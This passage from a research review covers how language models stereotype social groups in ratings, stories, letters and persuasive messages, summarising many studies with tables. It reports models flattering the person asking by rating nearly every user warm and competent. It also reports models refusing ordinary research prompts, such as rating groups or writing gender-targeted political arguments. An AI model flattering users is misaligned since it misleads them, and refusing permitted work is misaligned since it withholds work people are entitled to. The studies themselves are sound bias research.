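| Sociability | −.02 | .28 | .45 | −.14 |
| Ability | .25 | .55 | .67 | .23 |
| Assertiveness | .48 | .48 | .52 | .44 |
| Status | .17 | .28 | .31 | .10 |
| Health | −.75 | −.40 | −.50 | −.56 |

ChatGPT and Mixtral had received the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and the version of Llama 3 had not. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that this training explains the positive answers. Their comparison cannot isolate its effect, since the three models also differ in size and training data. *Artificial Impressions* gives their explanation some support, because it found that models without such training did not necessarily lean towards positive judgments.

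The skew affects some comparisons more than others. All three models brought up the 14 dimensions in nearly the same proportions as people did, with correlations of .94 to .96. The correlations were only .56 to .60 for direction, and .11 to .27 for how positive the words on each dimension were. Differences between groups remained despite the skew, and ChatGPT still described poor people more negatively than rich people on most dimensions. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot portrays old women as less capable should therefore compare them with another group in the same model, because almost every group has an ability score above zero.

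Refusals are harder to correct for, because a model is unlikely to refuse at random. Suppose it rates teachers and farmers but declines to rate Muslims. If the researcher drops the missing answers, the map will show mainly the groups that the model's developers considered harmless to discuss. An evasive answer can have the same effect without looking like a refusal. A model that gives every group a 3 would have no spread in its ratings, and so no bias by the measure of Di and colleagues, even if it wrote stereotyped stories about those groups.

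Models can also leave answers missing because they are unable to respond. When Nicolas and Caliskan asked the Llama 3 base model how positively it evaluated the groups, it mostly failed to respond, so they used the chatbot version for that question. Strict answer formats reduce missing answers, but they may also force a model to give a rating where it would otherwise have given a qualified answer or none. Reporting the share of missing answers for each group would let readers judge how much they matter.

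Wording can also change the answers. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa matched human judgments best with the pattern "That [group] is", while BERT did best with patterns such as "All [group] are" and "[Group] should be", although the last does not ask what a group is like. Newer models seem steadier in some respects. When Di and colleagues translated their prompts from Chinese into English, GLM-5.2's ratings fell by 0.47 points for warmth and 0.74 for competence, but the rankings of the regions correlated at .75 or more between the two languages in every model.

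In human surveys, it matters whether a question asks for society's view or the respondent's own, but this may matter less for models. Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) found that the two kinds of question produced highly overlapping sets of dimensions, although some prompts changed how often a dimension came up. These results are from *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, the published version of their work, which adds ChatGPT 4.5.

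Wording has the largest effect when a model judges the user. In *Artificial Impressions*, researchers had three small models write messages that a user with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", might send. They then gave each message back to the model that wrote it and asked for its impression of either "me" or the author of the text. An answer counted as correct if it matched the traits used to write the message.

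| Model | Warmth, "me" | Warmth, "the author" | Competence, "me" | Competence, "the author" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 48% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 52% | 81% | 52% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 48% | 74% | 57% | 61% |

When asked about "me", the models did little better than guessing between the two possible answers, which would be right about half the time, mainly because they called almost everyone warm and competent. This looks like flattery of the person asking, a known tendency of chatbots. The models did better on the same messages when asked about a third person, so their poor score on the first question does not mean they failed to detect the traits.

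### From a rating to unprompted text

A questionnaire has as many items about competence as about warmth, so the model has to rate a group on both. The writer of a character sketch, whether a person or a model, can leave either one out. A model could rate the competence of elderly people at 4 out of 5 and still generate a thousand sketches like Edith's that hardly mention competence.

Lists of traits come closer to ordinary writing than ratings on a fixed scale do, because the prompt does not set the topics. Nicolas and Caliskan report that the answers to their prompts predicted how the models described the same groups in stories. This finding is the most direct support for the questionnaire method, but it does not show that fixed-scale ratings would predict stories equally well.

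The regional study shows that the answer can depend on the task. Besides collecting ratings, Di and colleagues made the models choose between two candidates, such as applicants for a job or a university place, who differed only in their home region. Each model compared every pair of regions in both orders on nine tasks. The table gives the average spread (standard deviation) of the scores across regions. For choices, a region's score is the share of comparisons it won.

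| Model | Spread of ratings, scale of 1 to 5 | Spread of choices, scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the most even ratings but was among the models that discriminated most in their choices, while GLM-5.2 had the least even ratings and was among those that discriminated least. The contrast comes from the tasks about education and social life. On the three tasks about jobs, the two models tied for the smallest average spread, about 0.26.

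With 34 regions, the largest possible spread is about 0.30, reached when a model ranks all the regions in a strict order and always picks the higher one. Every model was close to that limit. A forced choice turns even a slight preference into a win, so the spread measures how consistently a model favoured some regions, not how strongly. Real applicants also differ in more than their home region, so a slight preference may decide fewer outcomes. In both tasks richer regions tended to do better, receiving higher competence ratings and winning the comparisons for jobs.

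*Artificial Impressions* examined models' internal activity instead of their stated opinions. It trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from this activity whether a message came from a warm or cold, competent or incompetent user. The probes were right 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence, and were much more accurate than the models' own answers about "me". In most of the models' layers, they also beat a classifier that used only the words of the message.

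A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers tested whether the impressions were related to the models' replies to real users. The impressions predicted the quality of the replies, as scored by another model, and how much the replies hedged. In the attitude triad, these measures are closer to behaviour than to belief. A model can call a user competent when asked and still give that user a worse answer. All three models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, so the findings may not apply to the leading chatbots.

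Stereotypes can also appear in text that never names the group. News reports in June 2026, including *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026), described a study of this kind about Jewish people. The study is *From Myth to Model* by Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead, published in *American Psychologist*.

The researchers asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo for 126 typically Jewish and 126 typically non-Jewish American names, such as Ethan Katz and Tyler Johnson. According to The Jerusalem Post, the list covered men and women aged 18 to 80, but Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* mentions only male names. ChatGPT then wrote a 100-word biography for each name that included an occupation, a home, and both good and bad traits. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, then had a different model rate the characters.

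The model rated the characters created from Jewish names as more competent, privileged and dominant, and as less warm, friendly and likable. American readers gave similar ratings. The 2002 surveys found the same image of Jews as competent but less warm. *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, in The Times of Israel, reports that the researchers connect this image with envy, as the SCM does.

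Since the second model never saw the names, it had to base its ratings on what the first model had written. That makes the study better evidence about generated text than a direct question about Jewish people would be. The cause of the difference in ratings is less certain, because the names Ethan Katz and Tyler Johnson may suggest different social classes as well as different religions. Biographies that made one a surgeon and the other a mechanic would produce a gap in rated competence even if they described identical personalities. Unlike an ordinary request for a story, the prompt also called for personality traits.

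## Warmth, competence and agency in generated stories and descriptions

In 2021 Li Lucy and David Bamman analysed gender in stories generated by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a paper about generated animal stories, they found that GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and linked masculine characters with high power. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) also cites their finding that masculine characters outnumbered feminine ones, as they do in books.

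For *Experimental Narratives*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80 stories on the theme of Pygmalion, the sculptor in Greek myth who falls in love with his statue. GPT-4 cast more female characters than the earlier GPT-3 results would suggest, but 28 of the 80 stories kept the traditional roles, with a man creating an artificial woman.

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compares stories that GPT-3.5 and Reddit users wrote from the same prompts. Both sets of stories described female protagonists in more positive and less dominant language than male ones, with more words about appearance and fewer about intellect. GPT-3.5's stories also varied less from one another, so someone reading many of them would see the same portrayal more often.

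Later researchers borrowed methods from two 2023 studies. In *Marked Personas*, Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky asked models to imagine a member of a group and describe that person. According to the summary in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), the models' descriptions of marginalised groups contained more racial stereotypes than comparable descriptions by people. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Yixin Wan and colleagues found that models described men and women differently in reference letters.

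### Seven groups in a questionnaire

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez used both a questionnaire and a writing task to test how models portray the same groups, so readers can see how much of a rating carries over into free text. The groups were women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. In August 2024, they tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small version of Llama 2, all of which have long since been replaced by newer models.

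Earlier surveys had left out several of these groups, so Ostrow and Lopez also questioned 97 people. Each answered 21 questions, three for each group. They rated from 1 to 5 how well a trait describes the group in the eyes of society, chose the most fitting word from a list of ten positive traits and their opposites, and gave keywords of their own. About four in five participants were 35 or younger. Only 2% identified as nonbinary, so the answers about nonbinary people are mostly other people's reports of how society views them.

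People rated women highest on warmth and men highest on competence. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed women, men, heterosexual people and nonbinary people in the same relative positions as people did, and put the other three groups in the middle. The models' rankings agreed strongly with the human rankings on competence and moderately on warmth. Gemini was the exception, because the groups it rated warmer were generally those it rated less competent.

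The models were also more positive than people, with average ratings between 3 and 4, while people's fell between 2 and 4. Some of this difference comes from the study's design. The models generally refused to apply words such as "cold" to a group, so Ostrow and Lopez removed the negative words from the models' version of the list. Gemini refused about a third of all prompts until they turned its safety settings off.

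The table gives the most common keywords from people and GPT-3.5. The last column lists the words most typical of GPT-3.5's stories and descriptions for each group.

| Group | People's keywords | GPT-3.5's keywords | Typical words in GPT-3.5's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive | individual, character, community, friends, beacon |
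| Bisexual people | confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous, indecisive | fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded, misunderstood | connection, vibrant, free, strong, attracted |
| Women | emotional, caring, weak, nurturing, insecure | compassionate, empathetic, nurturing, emotional, multitasking | presence, power, kindness, mountains, compassion |
| Men | strong, leader, confident, aggressive, leaders | competent, assertive, traditional, conservative, confident | dragon, demeanor, appearance, courage, shoulders |

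The keywords for men and women are similar in the first two columns. For nonbinary people, GPT-3.5 kept a keyword similar to "brave" but dropped "weird", "lost" and "weak". GPT-3.5's texts about the same groups are harder to match with either list.

### The same groups in free text

For the writing task, Ostrow and Lopez used five prompts. Three followed *Marked Personas*: imagine a member of the group and describe them, do the same without naming the identity, and imagine being a member and describe yourself. The other two asked for a story about a character from the group and for a description of such a character to use in a story. They report 50 texts for each group.

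A program then picked out the nouns, adjectives and verbs. Words that the stereotype content dictionary listed under sociability or morality counted as warmth, and those listed under ability or assertiveness counted as competence. In the earlier keyword task, the dictionary had covered 45% of the different words. For words not in the dictionary, the researchers averaged the embeddings of their own trait words for each dimension, and assigned a word to the dimension if its similarity to that average exceeded 0.55. They chose this threshold because the resulting assignments agreed best with the dictionary.

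On this measure, the results matched the human survey less closely than the questionnaire results did. The groups' relative competence still followed the survey, and most groups received more warmth words than competence words, but little else matched closely.

The scoring rule explains part of the difference. As Ostrow and Lopez describe it, the rule records that a word concerns warmth but not whether it indicates high or low warmth. If one story calls a woman "nurturing" twice and another calls a nonbinary character "cold" twice, both characters get the same warmth score, although a questionnaire would place them at opposite ends of the scale. In effect, the ratings measure how warm or cold a character seems, while the shares of words measure how often warmth comes up. Ostrow and Lopez's embedding rule cannot fix this because it uses an average of positive words with no negative words to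 subtract.

Stories also contain many words unrelated to traits. The most frequent words for every group were about bodies and places, such as "eyes", "hair", "village" and "town". Trait words may also describe someone other than the main character, such as a stranger who is kind to a lonely hero. And a hero usually has to accomplish something, which may be why "power" was typical of GPT-3.5's texts about women and "strong" of its texts about bisexual people. With 50 formulaic texts per group, a few plots can shift the totals.

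### Which words are typical of a group

To find the words that set one group's texts apart, Ostrow and Lopez adapted the method that Wan and colleagues had used on reference letters:

ratio = (probability of the word in the group's texts) ÷ (probability of the word in all the texts)

If "misunderstood" makes up 2 in every 1,000 words about nonbinary people and 0.5 in every 1,000 words overall, its ratio is 4. The paper calls this an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of probabilities. An odds ratio would first divide each probability by the probability that the word does not occur. For words this rare, the two ratios are almost identical (4.00 and 4.01).

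The high ranking of rare words matters more. If the seven groups' texts are equally long, a word that occurs in only one group's texts has a ratio of 7, the highest possible, whether it occurs once or fifty times. Unless the researcher requires a minimum count, one story can put a word at the top of the list, which is probably how "dragon" came to lead the list for men. The ratios are useful for finding passages to read, but they are poor evidence of a stereotype until the researcher has checked how many separate texts contain the word.

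### From a trait to a character's gender

Most studies name a group and look at the traits in the generated text. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model a trait and looked at the gender of the characters it wrote.

They used 28 attributes, of which 25 were personality traits and three were kinds of ending. Psychological research classes 12 of the attributes as stereotypically masculine, such as assertiveness, and 12 as feminine, such as empathy. Five models wrote 148,082 simple children's stories with no attribute in the prompt, or with one, two or six. A list of 14,255 names and other gendered words then gave each story a score:

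gap = (male words − female words) ÷ (male words + female words)

A gap of 0 means that male and female words are balanced. Without any attribute, GPT-4o's average gap was .432, which means that about 72% of its gendered words were male. The table shows how much adding one stereotyped attribute changed the gap from this baseline, with positive changes meaning a higher share of male words. The last column gives the share of cases in which the gap changed in the direction the psychological literature suggests.

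| Model | Gap with no attribute | Change with a feminine attribute | Change with a masculine attribute | Agreement with the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | −.057 | .029 | .063 | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | .426 | −.127 | .070 | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | .386 | −.225 | .144 | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | .468 | −.129 | .055 | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | .432 | −.206 | .097 | 64.7% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the stereotypes had a real but moderate effect on whom the models wrote about. Two attributes of the same gender had a stronger effect than one, while a masculine and a feminine attribute together roughly cancelled out. The smallest DeepSeek model looks unbiased, but its stories scored worst for quality and for showing the requested attribute.

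Flattering traits made stories more likely to be about women, even when the traits were stereotypically masculine. Masoudian and colleagues connect this with research showing that people tend to view women more positively than men. The pattern also fits the idea of benevolent sexism.

The gap measures the balance of male and female words in a story that involves a trait, not who has the trait. In a story about an aggressive uncle and the niece who stands up to him, the male and female words could balance exactly. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they wanted to measure the story as a whole. Their result therefore cannot be turned into a warmth or competence score for men or women.

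### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

In November 2026, Muthukumarana and colleagues published a comparison of stories generated for daughters and for sons. In a typical prompt, a father is telling a bedtime story to his daughter, and the family has its roots in Kenya. The researchers varied the narrator (12 roles), the country (35) and the child's gender, and 16 models wrote five stories for each combination. After removing refusals and failures, they had 62,873 stories. The prompts don't mention the child's interests, so any consistent difference between the two groups of stories comes from the words "daughter" and "son".

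The table gives dictionary matches per 1,000 words. The last column compares these counts with human judgments of 50 pairs of stories, which the researchers collected as a check.

| Dictionary | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Change for sons | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | .249 |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | .672 |
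| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% | not tested |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% | not tested |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | .044 |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% | not tested |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | .120 |

Stories for sons contained more language of agency and less of communion. When the researchers pooled the models, this held for all 12 narrators and all 35 countries. The differences in any one story are small. A 150-word story has about 5.2 agency words if it is for a son and about 4.8 if it is for a daughter. Sociability differs more, by nearly one word per story. A parent would not notice either difference, and a child who hears hundreds of such stories would hear only a slight difference in emphasis.

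To combine the two main dimensions, the researchers took the logarithm of the son-to-daughter ratio for each and subtracted one from the other:

alignment = log(agency for sons ÷ agency for daughters) − log(communion for sons ÷ communion for daughters)

After adjustment for the different prompts, the difference in the log ratio of agency words to communion words is .082 − (−.069) = .151. The ratio was therefore about 16% higher in sons' stories (e^.151 = 1.163). It was higher in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, although the difference was not significant for Mistral 7B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, about 49%.

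The same alignment score can come from different patterns of agency and communion. GPT-4.1 gave sons about as much agency as daughters but less communion, while Gemma 3 12B gave sons more agency and equal communion. A developer would have to correct a different dimension in each model, and the combined score would not show which one.

The narrator's gender made little difference to agency or communion, but it did affect sociability. Sons' stories had about 11% fewer sociable words than daughters' stories when the narrator was a woman, and about 18% fewer when the narrator was a man.

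### What readers made of the same stories

Three people read 50 matched pairs of these stories and rated, on a five-point scale, which story in each pair put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family. They agreed well, with alpha between .76 and .80 for every quality except work, which came up in too few stories to judge.

The three readers' judgments matched the word counts only for communion. For agency, ability and family, the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. A story can call its hero brave, strong and determined but have another character solve the problem. It can also show a girl repairing a boat without using any word from the ability dictionary. There are enough stories to establish that sons' stories contain more agency words, but this check does not support the claim that their heroes act more. The check also covered only fifty pairs, and the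 readers were all young engineers and native speakers of Sinhala, their country's majority language.

The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra score the 50 pairs and compared its scores with the median human scores. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from .18 to .36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is an exact match. The model therefore could not replace human readers, even though it was a strong model using the same written criteria and the readers largely agreed with each other.

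In one experiment, researchers looked for the mechanism in a small Llama model. They could tell from its internal activity, with nearly perfect accuracy, whether the prompt had mentioned a son or a daughter, which is unsurprising since the prompt states it. They then replaced the activity at the end of a "son" prompt with the activity from the matching "daughter" prompt, and vice versa. The stories changed no more than they did after random changes of the same size to the activity. The model may spread the information over more places than the one the researchers altered.

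### Old age in generated stories

Two groups of researchers have examined how models write about old people, so the sketch of Edith that opens this report has more recent evidence behind it than any other example.

Hong and Choi (2025), in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*, asked GPT-4o to describe the personality of a person aged 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and collected 100 answers for each age. They then trained a statistical model on sentences such as "These people are always friendly" to score any sentence for warmth and competence from −1 to 1.

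Descriptions of people aged 60 and over were warmer than those of people aged 10 and 20 and less competent than those of people aged 30 to 50. Warmth peaked at 40 and fell slightly afterwards, so old people were not the warmest group. Competence was highest at 30, at .402, and declined steadily only from 60. When KAIST, the researchers' institute in South Korea, publicised the work in June 2026, it simplified these results to say that GPT-4o presents old people as warm but less capable.

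Word counts show which facet of competence declined. The table gives the share of words in the descriptions that the stereotype content dictionary lists as high on each facet.

| Age described | Sociability | Morality | Ability | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.6% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| 90 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o used slightly more high-ability words for 90-year-olds than for 30-year-olds, probably because it calls old people wise and knowledgeable. Low-ability words rose from 1 at age 30 to 111 at age 90 but remained under 1% of the text. High-assertiveness words fell by more than half. This suggests that "less assertive" describes GPT-4o's old people better than "less capable", a difference that is lost when ability and assertiveness are combined into a single competence score.

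The sentence scores need some caution, because one of the sentences that Hong and Choi list as typical of low competence in old people is about learning to take a "laid-back attitude", which many readers would consider a compliment. The descriptions of people aged 70, 80 and 90 were also very alike, with similarities between .73 and .90.

In a later abstract, *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, Hong and Choi repeated the test on GPT-4o and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models presented people over 60 as warmer and less competent than younger people. The DeepSeek model described older people as less sociable than GPT-4o did, using words such as "quiet", and its descriptions varied more.

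### Who helps whom

Sojib and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B for 500-word stories on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking, making friends and career growth. Each prompt asked for a story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or a person, and the models produced 594 stories in total.

They wanted to find two kinds of prejudice. Hostile ageism treats old people as burdens or resents what they have. Benevolent ageism is kind and protective but assumes that old people cannot manage. The BIAS map links this treatment to pity, and Edith's neighbours are an example of it.

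Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each story without knowing which model wrote it or what age the prompt had specified. It recorded the protagonist's age, who solved the main problem and who helped. A younger character helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, and a character of the same age helped in 8%. Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the stories do not show that models write older people as unable to solve their problems. No person checked Claude's records, so the percentages depend on how it read the stories.

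Reading the stories revealed patterns that the coding had not captured. Old characters' social lives were often about loss, with dead spouses and distant children, while young characters made new friends. Technology helped old characters stay independent and young characters try new things. Help sometimes became control, as in one story where a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad", and another where a refrigerator locks away the meat for its owner's protection.

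Praise could also depend on the stereotype. The sentence that gave the paper its title, "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change", is a compliment only if readers expect old women not to be eager. A dictionary-based method would score "eager" as favourable and miss "despite". When old people succeed in these stories, the narrator has often just implied that they would not be expected to.

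The word "for" in the prompts is a weakness because "a story for an older adult" could mean one that an older adult would enjoy reading. Gemini also named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, so its stories are closer to variations on one character than to independent samples.

Generated text can combine stereotypes about gender and age. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical men and women. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced, and it rated older men higher even when the starting information was the same. Counting warm or competent words would miss the difference in work experience.

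### Messages addressed to women and men

Models also write to people, and the wording can carry a stereotype about the reader. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models for persuasive messages to a colleague, sibling or friend, and for political arguments aimed at an audience. They wrote each request twice, once with "female" and once with "male".

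In one pair of messages, Llama 3.3 told a brother that learning a language would be a "game-changer" for his career and a challenge to take on, but told a sister that it would be a chance to spend time together. Both messages are friendly, and neither describes the recipient.

GPT-4o compared the two messages in each pair on 19 qualities, including agentic and communal language, politeness and appeals to emotion or to reason. It gave each a score from −3 to 3. Because a judge may favour whichever text comes first, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and combined the scores:

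score = (score in the first order − score in the reversed order) ÷ 2

If the judge's warmth score is +2 when the woman's message comes first and −1 when the order is reversed, the combined score is 1.5. If the score is +2 in both orders, the judge is favouring whichever text comes first, and the combined score is 0.

The models consistently wrote more communal, affectionate and polite messages to women, with more appeals to emotion, and more agentic and direct messages to men, with more appeals to reason. GPT-5 distinguished between women and men more than GPT-4.1 did, so newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many requests for political arguments aimed at one gender that the researchers dropped both models from that part of the study.

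Two features of the method may enlarge the difference. Few people would write "my female coworker" in a request unless her gender mattered, so the phrase may prompt the model to use that detail. The messages can also reveal the reader's gender, as "Hey bro" does, so the judge could apply its own stereotypes to the rest of the text. Pauli and colleagues compared their results with other evaluation methods partly to guard against the judge's errors.

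In these findings, unlike the others in this section, agency and communion describe a way of speaking to someone. A warm message to a woman implies that warmth will persuade her, not that she is warm.

### Hardship and absence

Warmth and competence do not capture some of the most consistent patterns in generated stories. In the texts that Ostrow and Lopez collected, a nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and "whispers and sideways glances" followed them. A lesbian character faced discrimination all her life. Villagers condemned a bisexual character as a threat to their morals. All three language models often described these groups with words about struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice".

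Most readers would sympathise with these characters. Any words the dictionary picks up are likely to be favourable, because a character who survives persecution is described as brave and resilient. "Brave" counts towards competence, but survey respondents also used it for nonbinary people, alongside "lost" and "weak". The stereotype is that such a life is mainly suffering and endurance. In the attitude triad, the villagers' contempt is affect and the whispers are behaviour, and neither is a trait of the hero.

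Sojib and colleagues cite a similar finding that generated text has portrayed disabled people as dependent on an able-bodied rescuer. To find such patterns, an analyst has to record what happens to the characters and how often the plot depends on their identity. For example, the analyst could compare the share of stories about each group in which someone rejects the main character because of their identity. If the share is 60% for bisexual characters and 2% for heterosexual ones, the stories define bisexual characters by hardship, regardless of the warmth scores.

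Generated stories can also leave a group out. When Sojib and colleagues asked for a story about "a person", the protagonists' median age was 30. Only 6% were between 40 and 59, and 15 of the 198 were 60 or older, all of them in Gemini's stories. A measure of how texts portray middle-aged people would not reveal this, because it can score only the middle-aged characters that appear. Sojib and colleagues also cite the animal stories in *Neutrality Bites*, where the models disproportionately chose masculine when they gave an animal a gender that the prompt had left open.

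### How a character is drawn

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) automates another way of describing characters, which the literary critic Baruch Hochman proposed in 1985. Its classifier, CASPER ("Character's Portrayal Classifier"), assigns a protagonist one quality from each of eight opposing pairs.

| Quality | Opposite | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised | Natural | Whether the character is an idealised or exaggerated type or resembles an ordinary person |
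| Coherent | Incoherent | Whether actions, speech and inner life fit together |
| Whole | Fragmentary | Whether the reader gets a full personality or only parts of one |
| Literal | Symbolic | Whether the character also stands for an idea |
| Complex | Simple | Whether several traits and motives pull against each other |
| Transparent | Opaque | Whether the reader learns the character's thoughts and motives |
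| Dynamic | Static | Whether the character changes |
| Closed | Open | Whether the ending settles the character's fate |

The researchers collected 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum for writers and had Llama 70B write a prompt to fit each one. Eight models, from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and GPT families, wrote 4,400 stories from those prompts. Llama 70B then classified the protagonists.

Most protagonists in both the human and the generated stories were coherent, whole and transparent. The generated protagonists were more likely to be stylised, to stand for an idea, to change during the story and to reach a settled ending. Most of the human stories left something about the protagonist unresolved. Larger models did not produce a noticeably different mix of characters from smaller ones.

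Warmth and competence do not measure how stylised a character is, which is close to what people mean when they call a character a stereotype. Two versions of Edith could score the same on both dimensions. One is stylised and symbolic, a sweet old lady who bakes and beams and exists to teach her nephew the value of kindness. The other is natural and complex. She is kind to the neighbours because she is lonely, resents it a little, and forgets things mostly when her nephew is watching.

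CASPER can also detect whether a character changes during a story, which an average score doesn't show. If Edith can't work her new phone at the start but is teaching people on her street to use theirs by the end, CASPER would classify her as dynamic.

The classifications are rougher than the definitions suggest. Two experts who read 100 stories agreed only moderately (kappa = .56), and Brei and colleagues say that the classifier is less accurate than people. They compared stories by genre, not by the protagonist's gender, age or sexuality, so the results don't show whether models are more likely to write an old woman as a type than a young man. Testing that would require sorting the same 4,400 stories, or new ones, by who the protagonist is.
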